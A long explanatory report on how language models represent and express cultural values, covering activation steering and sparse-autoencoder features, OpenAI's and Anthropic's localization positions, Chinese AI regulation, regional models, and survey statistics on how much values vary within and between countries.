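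The researchers built the vectors from 12,000 dilemmas and tested them on the other 2,400. They steered only the half of the layers where the two kinds of answer differed most, and only when the hidden state already pointed somewhat in the value's direction. They scaled each vector to a length of 1, so their α of 1 isn't comparable with the α values Dang and colleagues used.

Across four models and four languages, steering raised the average rating of the value-aligned options by 5.9 points on a scale that runs to 100. Two cases account for about 40 percent of the total gain: Mistral-7B in Chinese, which rose from 63.6 to 83.4, and Llama 3.1 8B in Russian, which rose from 81.7 to 99.8. Most of the other starting scores were between 87 and 94, so they had less room to rise. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, gained only 1.3 points on average.

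Vectors built from the Chinese dilemmas also raised the ratings in all five other languages in a transfer test, which included new translations into French and Vietnamese. This suggests that a model represents these values in partly the same way across languages. A developer might then need only one set of dilemmas, even though the model's default answers vary by language.

It is less clear that the vectors represent anything specifically Chinese. The options that go against the values reflect motives such as nepotism, racial superiority, abuse of power and "Laziness in Governance". Most Swedes and Egyptians would presumably reject these too. A vector built from such pairs could represent responsible behaviour in general, which would also help explain why it transfers so easily.

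The test on open-ended answers fits that interpretation. On 371 prompts from FLAMES, a Chinese safety test, steering made the answers less harmful in all four categories. In another test, based on the English dataset ValuePrism, accuracy improved for five of seven values and fell slightly for democracy. These results show that the vectors work outside the original dilemmas, but less harmful answers don't necessarily reflect Chinese values more closely.

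Steering only selected layers reduced the side effects. Qwen3-8B lost at most half a point on three groups of exam questions. Steering every layer lowered the model's support for the values and nearly halved a measure of how varied its wording was.

### Features for individualism and collectivism

A steering vector may mix a value with other things that differ between the two sets of answers, such as their tone. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these ingredients. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers train it to rebuild the original hidden state from this list while keeping the following total low:

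loss = squared error in the rebuilt hidden state + λ × sum of the feature values

The first part rewards accuracy, the second keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as family duty. To steer with a feature, a researcher adds its direction to the hidden state, as with any other vector.

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) developed a way to find features for personality traits and ran a small pilot on individualism and collectivism. They took 16 statements from a psychological scale and had a language model write 20 situations for each statement, with one individualist and one collectivist reaction to each situation, giving 320 pairs. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction, then checked whether changing those features affected the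 answer to a question.

Steering one feature in layer 22 changed the model's answer in both directions. Without steering, the model said that independence and interdependence both matter but that interdependence matters more. With strong negative steering, it no longer said that independence also matters. With strong positive steering, it called independence "of paramount importance". A feature in layer 8 had a similar effect.

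The pilot shows that such features exist, but it provides little evidence of how reliable they are, because Zhang and colleagues report excerpts for two features and no success rates. The question was also directly about independence, so the answers don't show whether the model would change its advice about a family quarrel.

Their larger study of personality shows why researchers need to test what a feature does. One feature was a good sign that a text was about conscientiousness, since it was active in 88 percent of the conscientious reactions and 10 percent of the others, but changing it hardly affected the model's answers. Three psychologists accepted only 138 of the 723 candidate features, or 19 percent, as having the expected effect.

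Even a feature that passes one such test can have a misleading label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was most active when the model explained that it was only an AI. Researchers would normally label it "AI self-disclaimer" and check the label by steering once at a typical strength.

The two researchers tried a range of strengths instead. At one setting, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 percent, as expected from the label. But the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6 to 100 percent, and the text stayed fluent. The label described when the feature was active but left out much of what it could cause. A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B produced a contemplative, philosophical voice, although only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition.

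The same mistake would be easy to make with cultural values, although this work wasn't about culture and a check of 50 Qwen features found no further clear cases. A feature active in stories about family duty might seem to represent collectivism, but amplifying it could just make the model mention relatives more often. To find out, a researcher would have to amplify the feature at several strengths and read the model's advice on subjects unrelated to families.

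Adjusting several features at once carries a further risk. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing any one of three features at moderate strength did not disrupt ordinary tasks, but suppressing all three together made the model write recipes in the usual layout with meaningless codes in place of some ingredients. Random changes of similar size almost never did this. A developer who adjusts religion, gender roles and obedience at once would therefore need to test the combination as well as each adjustment.

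### Is a survey axis a real direction in the model?

Researchers can calculate a difference between any two sets of activations, so finding a steering vector doesn't prove that a model organises values along a survey axis. The evidence is stronger if the vector also distinguishes between new examples and changes the model's answers as predicted.

Being able to read a value from the hidden states doesn't show that it affects the text. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to academic articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to guess the nationality from the activations. At layer 18, it was right 96.8 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the words of the text did no better than chance, and the complete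 British and Chinese texts showed no significant differences in grammar or tone.

The model therefore kept information about nationality that had little visible effect on its writing. That information may be just a trace of the prompt, which stated the nationality and remained available to the network throughout. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a probe shows what information someone can recover from a network, not whether the network uses it.

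The results for Chinese Social Values show a similar gap. The vectors separated the two kinds of option best for freedom and friendliness, and worst for the rule of law and equality. But when Xu and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B in Chinese, it chose the value-aligned option 15.6 percentage points more often for the rule of law, the largest increase, and 0.2 points less often for freedom.

The Inglehart–Welzel axes have better support, because pushing the models along them changed their choices in new scenarios, and reversing the push reversed the change. But the nearly identical paths suggest that both vectors may mostly capture one broader contrast, perhaps between socially liberal and conservative answers. Dang and colleagues also didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, so some of the movement could come from disturbing the network in any direction.

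None of these five studies tested whether steered values last through a long conversation. A vector may have an advantage over a prompt because a program can add it again at every word, however long the conversation gets. But adding it repeatedly also gives damage more time to build up. In the Qwen3-1.7B tests, many steered answers began fluently and then repeated the same phrases. The usual automatic check missed this because it looked for single repeated words and very short answers.

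Untested topics are a similar problem. Dang and colleagues tested new scenarios, but these covered the same ten survey questions as those used to build the vectors, so they can't show what a model steered toward India's position would say about caring for an elderly parent or lending money to a cousin. Someone in the position of Barkin's friend would also reply to the first advice, add details and perhaps object. A useful test would be to steer a model, let people continue such conversations for dozens of messages, and check whether the later advice still made sense and reflected the intended values.

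## What do developers and governments do about local values?

OpenAI allows localized versions of ChatGPT to change the language and tone of an answer but not the balance of facts, unless local law requires it. Anthropic hasn't decided how far Claude's values should vary between languages. Chinese law requires chatbots offered to the public to follow official values. Elsewhere, governments and companies have backed regional models, mainly to improve language skills and local knowledge.

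### What OpenAI lets a country change

Localization means adapting one general model to a place's language, law and norms within limits that apply everywhere. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's limits. It responds to governments that want AI that follows their laws and reflects their culture but can't build a leading model themselves.

OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, it runs in the AI Leap app, which has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. The Estonian Language Institute is helping improve the underlying models' performance and cultural accuracy. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app ask students questions instead of just giving answers.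 Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation behind the app, wants students in distress to see Estonia's emergency number, 112, and local youth services rather than the American 911.

Most of these changes concern language and facts. Replying with questions does put a student's own effort ahead of a quick answer, but many teachers in Finland or Brazil would share that value.

OpenAI applies its red-line principles to every version, whoever runs it:

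- Nobody may use its models for severe harm, such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance.
- Nobody may use them for manipulation or for targeted or large-scale exclusion, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.
- OpenAI will safeguard people's privacy when they use its models.

In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, the company also promises access to reliable safety information, openness about important rules, and a limit on localization. That limit depends on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Localization may override only guidelines, which cover matters such as tone and style. Presenting facts objectively is a user-level rule, so a country's version can be more formal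 but can't leave out one side of a dispute. A user who explicitly asks for a one-sided argument can still get one.

OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, which a model shouldn't steer. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT through system messages, the instructions it adds to conversations itself.

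Values fall between tone and facts. Facts can't settle whether the reply to Barkin's friend should have put family harmony above his own preferences, but the choice affects much more than tone. On moral questions, the Model Spec instructs the model to describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side, except on violations of fundamental human rights such as slavery. This works when a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, but it is harder to apply to a request for advice, because a list of views is little help to someone who has to decide what to do tonight.

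Local law is an exception to the limit on localization. OpenAI promises that if a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also identify anything it adds. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request violates the law. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover laws that also ban such messages.

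OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and organisations that run ChatGPT for their members, to follow the principles it promises to follow in its consumer products, but it doesn't require them to. The principles also appear to be optional for ChatGPT Edu, the product behind the Estonian app, as they would be for a version for a government's own staff. The promise to preserve the balance of facts is therefore weaker for the versions that governments ask for than for ordinary ChatGPT.

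### Country versions since February

That gap could matter in the United Arab Emirates. Albergotti reports that OpenAI is working on a version of its chatbot for the country's government with G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the president's brother. This version should be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and may restrict some content, but OpenAI will keep offering its global version there. According to someone involved in the work, the UAE would like its chatbot to take political positions that match those of its rulers. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and the partners were still working out the details at the time. If the account is accurate, the UAE wants localization to change the chatbot's political positions as well as its dialect.

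By May, OpenAI's education programme also included Greece, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, Jordan and a body representing Italian universities, while Singapore was joining. OpenAI (2026) reported mostly on training and use. In Kazakhstan, for example, more than 84,000 educators had completed training, and Singapore plans to help students learn their mother tongues. These reports don't show whether the models' answers reflect local values. OpenAI says a later partnership with Chile supports public administration, civil servants' skills and local startups. Estonia's programme is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems.

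OpenAI's rules on localization seem to have stayed the same since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Model Spec, and neither entry mentions localization. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

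### Anthropic's undecided position

Claude's constitution doesn't specify how values should vary between languages, and Anthropic isn't sure how much of the variation it has measured is desirable. Some of it may suit a language's conversational norms, and some may mean that Claude serves certain speakers less well. Anthropic writes that deciding how much variation is desirable would require understanding and weighing the views of each language's speakers. It suggests asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, then checking how their answers relate to the values Claude expressed.

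If Claude's values were set by language rather than by country, Arabic speakers in Egypt and the Emirates would get the same Claude, while an Indian who writes in both Hindi and English would get two different versions. Users' trust is also an imperfect guide, because someone may trust a flattering reply about a business plan more than an accurate one.

### Official values in Chinese law

China directly regulates the values in chatbots' answers. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the core socialist values, 12 official values that include patriotism, freedom and friendliness. The same clause bans content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred,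 pornography and harmful false information.

A Chinese standards committee turned this requirement into a test in 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* covers training text, models and safety measures. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from a set it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those from a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, culture and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding these subjects. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

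The test defines violations of core socialist values mainly by listing banned content, much of it political. It doesn't specify how friendliness, one of those values, should affect advice about a quarrel between brothers. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that models from China gave survey answers closer to those of Germans than of Chinese people. A model can avoid all the banned content and still rate divorce as more acceptable than most people in China do. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a copy of an open DeepSeek model that someone runs in Jakarta.

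Enforcement may become harder as models get smaller. Albergotti argues that governments will struggle to control open models that run on a phone, especially if dissidents share their own fine-tuned versions.

### What regional models offer

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence is leading the development of Latam-GPT, an open model, with institutions across Latin America. The project aims to represent the region's languages, history and culture better than foreign models do. More local text could help with all three without settling which values the model should express. Values differ within the region: Uruguay was one of the two countries whose answers were closest to GPT's in the study by Atari and colleagues, while countries such as Colombia are much more traditional.

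Two Indonesian companies, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and GoTo, launched Sahabat-AI in 2024 for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. They built the first versions on SEA-LION, a family of Southeast Asian models funded by Singapore's government. The developers tested the models on tasks such as translation, summarising, judging the sentiment of a text, and answering Indonesian exam questions. These tests measure language skills and knowledge, so a model could do well on all of them and still give advice that conflicts with local values, such as telling Barkin's friend to cut off his relatives.

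There is slightly more evidence about the values of ALLaM, a model from Saudi Arabia's state data and AI authority. When Zahraei and colleagues switched the language to Arabic, ALLaM kept more of the differences between countries than Llama did, but this doesn't show that its default values match those of Saudis.

### Advice to a gay user

Suppose a 26-year-old man tells a chatbot that he is gay, that nobody knows, and that his parents have chosen a wife for him. He asks whether he should tell them. In his country, 90 percent of survey respondents say homosexuality can never be justified, and the law punishes sex between men.

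A developer could make the model follow the majority's values, apply a rights floor (a minimum set of rights that no local norm can override), or start from the user's own aims. The differences are clearer if the man's father also writes to the model, asking how to make his son change.

| Policy | Reply to the son | Reply to the father |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-following | Keep this to yourself, accept the marriage and try to overcome your feelings. | Insist on the marriage and ask a religious leader to speak to him. |
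| Rights floor | Being gay is not a wrong you have done, and nobody may force you to marry. Telling people could put you in danger, so plan for your safety first. | Don't threaten him, force him to marry or send him for treatment to change him. |
| User-led | Do you want your parents to know, or mainly to avoid the marriage? How might they react, and could you support yourself? | What worries you most? Here are some ways to persuade him. |

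The reply that follows the majority treats the son as an outsider, although he belongs to the culture as much as his neighbours do. It also takes people's answer to one question as their answer to another. Someone who tells an interviewer that homosexuality is never justified might still not want a brother to enter a marriage that will make two people unhappy.

A defender of this policy could argue that a foreign company has no right to overrule a society's morals, and that the man has to live among people who hold them. The second point is about risk, which the other two policies can also take into account. The survey result helps him judge how his parents and neighbours might react.

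The rights floor excludes the most harmful advice but leaves most of the decision open. The man could tell his parents, refuse the match without giving the real reason, or move to another city first. Someone also has to choose which rights to include. Governments disagree about gay rights, so a developer takes a side whether or not the floor protects gay people. The United Nations Human Rights Council's first resolution on sexual orientation and gender identity passed by 23 votes to 19 in 2011.

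A user-led model could help a devout man who wants to stay celibate and another who wants to emigrate, without telling either that his values are wrong. But it helps any user, including the father. The son might also ask how to hide the truth from the woman he is about to marry, and asking him about his own aims would not protect her. A user-led policy therefore needs minimum protections for people outside the conversation.

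OpenAI's rules come closest to this combination. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks whether to leave a partner. In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user that only they can decide and asks when things began to change. Local law could still conflict with OpenAI's rules, because a warning about arrest or the address of a support group might be both safety information, which OpenAI promises to provide, and content that the law bans.

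Privacy may matter more than the wording of the advice to a gay man using a chatbot run by a government that prosecutes gay men. Visak told GovInsider that Estonian law treats students' chats as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without the student's explicit consent. The man would need at least that much protection before confiding in the chatbot.

### Who speaks for a country?

Official values can differ from surveyed ones because governments write them as goals for citizens, often in words that almost anyone could accept. Survey questions cover more specific matters, such as whether divorce can be justified or how much people trust the courts. A Chinese official and a critic of the government might both support "democracy" and "the rule of law" but disagree about what those values require, and the government decides which meaning a chatbot has to follow.

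Results from Indonesia suggest that an official ideology is an unreliable guide to people's choices. When Supryadi and colleagues told models to answer as citizens guided by Pancasila, the country's official ideology, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched those of real Indonesians better, but GPT-5.4's matched them slightly less well.

Surveys don't settle the matter either. People may hide their views from an interviewer in a country where criticism is dangerous, and interviewers skip some questions. World Values Survey interviewers in Egypt didn't ask about homosexuality, so a developer who relied on that survey would have no Egyptian data on the question behind the man's problem.

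Who can legitimately speak for a country depends on the decision. A government has a good claim to choose a school app's curriculum or the emergency number the app displays, because it already runs schools and emergency services. Its claim to define citizens' values is weaker, even if they elected it, because an election can change the government's official position in a day, while people's views on family or religion usually change over decades. An unelected ruler's claim is weaker still, yet OpenAI's exception for legal compliance doesn't distinguish between a parliament's laws and a monarch's decrees.

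Developers can also ask people directly which replies they prefer. In one OpenAI study, participants ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and a model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Comparing the rankings can show where people object to the company's rules, although the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The participants would have to be a representative sample of a country's people to speak for that country. Even then, a panel that decided by majority could choose the table's first row for the gay man.

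## How much do people within one culture disagree about values?

Most of the variation in people's values is between individuals in the same country, not between countries. Even on sexuality and religion, where countries differ most, nationality explains less than a third of the variation on average. A national average can therefore misrepresent the values of a large part of the population. Language models often make this worse, because their answers on many subjects vary less than people's do.

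### Splitting the variation in two

Statisticians measure variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For people grouped by country, it has two parts:

total variance = between-country variance + within-country variance

Within-country variance is the part of the total variance that comes from differences among people in the same country. In a hypothetical example, people in two countries of equal size rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. The country averages are 4 and 6, and the standard deviation within each country is 2. The overall average is 5, so each country's average is 1 point away from it and the between-country variance is 1² = 1. The within-country variance is the square of the standard deviation, 2² = 4. Country therefore explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the total variance. Researchers call this share the intraclass correlation.

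The two populations overlap heavily, even though a gap of two points looks large on a chart of national averages. If the answers roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a researcher picks one person at random from each country, the difference between their answers averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of √(4 + 4), or about 2.8. In about 24 percent of such pairs, the person from the stricter country is the more accepting one. Someone guessing a person's country from this one answer would be right only 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

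A person's country can be guessed far more accurately from answers to many questions than from one. With nine questions that each had the same gap and were unrelated within each country, the guess would be right about 93 percent of the time. Two populations can therefore be easy to tell apart even though most of the variation on every question lies within them.

Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated how much of the variation in answers to 243 World Values Survey questions is explained by country, using data from 87,882 people in 59 countries. On every question, answers varied at least as much within countries as between them. On average, country explained 31 percent of the variation for questions about sexuality, 26 percent for religion, 17 percent for corruption and for migration, 13 percent for the economy, and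 9 percent for science and technology. It explained very little of the variation in answers about the importance of family, because people nearly everywhere called family important.

Country explains much less of the variance in Hofstede's data, which many tests of language models use. According to *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), Hofstede acknowledged that nationality accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in individuals' answers. The paper also cites a 2002 review by Oyserman and colleagues, in which country explained 1.2 percent of the variance in how individualist people were. A model that exactly matches the American average on individualism can therefore still be poor at predicting an individual American's answers.

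### Are nations cultural units at all?

Social scientists disagree about what these small shares mean. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared answers from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and WVS samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that this agreement refutes strong claims that culture determines values.

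Of all the values studied, only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. Barkin's Indonesian friend also faced a question of conformity in his family dispute, because he had to weigh his own preferences against his relatives' expectations. Nationality may therefore be more informative than usual for his question.

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend nations as cultural units. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so studying differences between individuals is the wrong way to look for it. They compare national culture to a gravitational field, with individuals' values scattered around a national centre, and averaging removes much of the scatter. In World Values Survey data, country explained most of the variation in answers averaged by town or region. Ethnic, linguistic and religious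 groups, and social categories such as age or class, explained almost nothing more.

Fischer and Schwartz used the intraclass correlation for individuals, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues used averages, and the same data can give a low figure by the first method and a high figure by the second. If the two imaginary countries are divided into towns of 100 people each, and the towns differ only by chance, individual differences largely cancel out in the town averages. The variance of those averages within a country is then 4/100, or 0.04. Country explains 1/(1 + 0.04), or 96 percent, of the variance between towns, but only 20 percent of the variance between people.

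Random groups of 100 compatriots would also give 96 percent, so a high figure doesn't prove that a national culture makes people's values more alike. It does rule out large differences between towns in the same country. If the town averages within each country had a standard deviation of 1, country would explain only about half of the variance between towns. The finding about ethnic and religious groups is better evidence that nations matter, because it compares country with other ways of grouping people. But Zhu and colleagues found subjects on which country was not the best predictor.

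Both sides can therefore be right about their own statistic. A chatbot replies to one person at a time, so the share for individuals indicates how much it can learn from a user's nationality. The figures for towns are more relevant to a ministry checking whether one version of a school app would suit the whole country.

### Measuring the distance between two populations

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues turned the share explained by country into a measure of cultural distance, which they published in *Psychological Science* in 2020. They borrowed the fixation index from population genetics, where it measures how much of the genetic variation in two populations lies between them. In place of genes, they used answers to WVS questions. In its simplest form, for one question and two populations of equal size, the measure is:

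distance = between-population variance / total variance

A distance of 0 means that the same share of each population gives each answer, and 1 means that everyone within a population agrees but the two populations give different answers. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another answer yes to a question. The average is 60 percent, and each country is 0.2 away from it, so the between-population variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no question is the share of yes times the share of no, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The distance is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. Even with a gap as large as 40 percentage points, about 83 percent of the variation is within the two countries.

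This measure accounts for how much people within each country disagree, unlike distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If the countries in two pairs are equally far apart on the map, the pair with more disagreement within its countries will have the smaller cultural distance. Atari and colleagues used this measure to calculate how culturally distant countries are from the United States.

### Country and social group in Europe

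Most tests of language models compare the models with whole countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) instead compares them with 50,116 individuals from the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. Besides country, it looks at 15 characteristics of each respondent: gender, generation, education, occupation, main activity, income, how well the household copes on its income, money troubles in childhood, immigration background, membership of the ethnic majority, religious denomination, religiosity, type of place they live in, time online and interest in politics.

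Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral answered the survey's questions about values and opinions 20 times each, in English and with no country named. (One of the ten was Mistral Medium 3.5, counted twice at different reasoning settings.) The researchers took each model's most common answer and compared it with every respondent's:

score = average over all questions of (1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options)

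If a person answers 2 on a five-step scale and the model answers 4, that question scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused to answer in all 20 attempts. Most of these were about controversial subjects or particular institutions, so dropping them may have removed some of the sharpest disagreements.

The average score ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These averages are a poor way to rank the models, because a model can score well by giving answers near the middle of the scale, which are never far from anyone's. Mistral Large tends to give such answers and came second at 0.71.

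Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest, 0.090 apart, which is nearly half a step per question on a five-step scale. The gaps for any single social characteristic were smaller. The largest was for religious denomination, with Protestants scoring 0.051 higher than Muslims. People who were most comfortable on their household's income scored 0.039 higher than those who struggled most, while women scored less than 0.01 higher than men. The models also matched the values of people with more education and white-collar jobs more closely. People on farms or in the countryside scored higher than those in big cities. The people who spent the least time online and those who spent the most both scored above average.

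Wightman and colleagues tested whether the models match Swedes better than Bulgarians only because Sweden has more educated people and fewer religious ones. They gave more weight to respondents who were unusual for their country, so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The gaps between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. However, the weighting didn't fully even out religious denomination, so religion may still account for some of the apparent effect of country.

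The researchers then tried to predict each person's score from their country, their social characteristics, or both. They tested the predictions on people whose data they had held back:

| Information used | Share of variance explained, across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% to 27.8% |
| 15 social characteristics alone | Similar to country, or less |
| Both together | 27.8% to 42.8% |

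The 27.8 percent in the first row is for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 27.8 percent in the last row is for DeepSeek V4. The lowest figure, 7.3 percent, is for Mistral Large and is hard to reconcile with the others. If country explained 7.3 percent of the variance and social characteristics explained no more than that, the two together should explain at most about 15 percent, unless particular combinations of country and characteristics had a large effect. Mistral Large was the only model for which including such combinations clearly helped, but they would have to account for almost half of the total. For the other nine models, country alone explained at least 15 percent.

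Wightman and colleagues' predictions improved considerably when they added social characteristics to country, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues had found that these characteristics added almost nothing. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wightman and colleagues were predicting how well individuals match a model, and two people with opposite values can match it equally well. Country and social characteristics together still left more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of that is noise in people's answers, and the rest comes from differences between people of the same country, class and faith.

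How much country explains also depends on the choice of questions. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz's values. Country then explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to social characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained much more than social characteristics did. The full set of questions also covers gay rights, climate change, trust and European unification, and answers on these depend partly on a country's politics and media. Someone who defines values as broad personal priorities will therefore find country less important than someone who also includes opinions on public issues.

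### One set of replies for 15,000 people

Survey answers may not show which replies people want from a chatbot. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people directly, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. About 70 percent of the prompts related to one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

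Each participant saw 20 prompts in a local language and chose one of four replies to each. Two replies leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and the last was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. A grieving user, for instance, could receive comfort that draws on faith or a secular reminder that healing takes time. Secular or self-expressive choices scored 1, balanced ones 0.5, and traditional or survival-oriented ones 0. The main analysis excluded choices of Llama's default answer.

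In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the balanced reply, with a substantial share in each of the map's four quarters. Some of this spread is noise, and the quarters include some people with no firm preference. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per axis, if the prompts were evenly divided, so someone who picked at random among the three written replies would often score 0.15 points or more from the centre.

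Noise can't explain the models' position. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and a program based on GPT-4o judged which values each reply favoured. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the quadrant for secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of the human scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both axes. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.

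This uniformity also limits what models can learn from human preferences. If every reply is secular, a religious person can pick only the best secular one, and the data won't show what they wanted. When models wrote sets of four replies independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional reply and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one.

Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to ask a model to write all four replies at once and tell it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The figures rose to 60 percent for traditional replies and 53 percent for survival-oriented ones, even though the instruction mentioned neither kind.

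They then fine-tuned two Llama models towards each end of both axes. Models trained on independently written replies beat the originals about as often as chance, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Models trained on replies that one model had written to differ won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies for training and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn a preference from the data, not whether religious users would like its answers.

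The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, the dataset that Agarwal and colleagues later compared with PLURAL. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. In each conversation, the annotator first chose from four replies, three written to differ and one default reply from Llama. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how a group divided instead of treating one person's choice as everybody's. Annotators explained their choice for 44 percent of the comparisons. The annotators are less representative than the 15,000 survey participants. The researchers recruited them through a data-labelling platform, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

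### Testing whether a group shares one set of answers

A wide spread of answers can mean that people hold variations of one view, or that they belong to groups with different views. Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced in anthropology in 1986, can help distinguish these cases. It starts from a table of answers, with a row for each person and a column for each question, and doesn't assume which answers are correct.

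The researcher first calculates how closely each pair of people's answers correlate, which produces an agreement matrix. A standard technique then breaks the matrix down into factors, or independent patterns of agreement, and each factor has an eigenvalue (λ) that measures its strength. The share of agreement that the first factor explains is:

share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Here n is the number of people. If one factor dominates, the group seems to share a single set of answers. A common rule of thumb is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. Two imaginary groups of four people show the difference:

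| Group | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair correlates at 0.8 | 85% | 5% |
| Two pairs, correlating at 0.8 within each pair and 0 between them | 45% | 45% |

A person's "competence" is how strongly their answers follow the first factor. The researcher estimates the group's shared answers by averaging everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence. The term suits questions of knowledge, such as which plants cure a fever, better than questions of value. A Greek atheist may get a low competence score on questions about religion while knowing what most Greeks believe.

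In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to WVS answers on 12 subjects in ten countries. Five are ethnically diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five are less so (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). For each country, ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered the questions under six prompts, which gave 60 rows of answers. The researchers checked how often the models' shared answers matched the people's, and subtracted the first factor's share among people from its share among models. A positive difference is a sign of consensus inflation, meaning that a model shows more agreement within a culture than its people have.

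These are the averages for five subjects. The differences are in percentage points:

| Subject | Matching answers, diverse countries | Difference in agreement, diverse countries | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Difference in agreement, less diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 100% | +16.7 | 80% | +17.6 |
| Corruption | 80% | +22.8 | 88% | +12.1 |
| Science and technology | 36% | +20.2 | 48% | +15.0 |
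| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −3.1 | 36% | −30.5 |
| Ethical values | 34% | −10.1 | 50% | −21.6 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the answers that people share but exaggerated how widely people share them. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. On well-being, people agreed with one another more than the models did, and much more in the less diverse countries. Many of the well-being questions are about respondents' own lives, such as how happy or healthy they are, so a model has to invent an answer. The models agreed more than people did on ten of the 12 subjects in the diverse countries and on eight in the less diverse ones.

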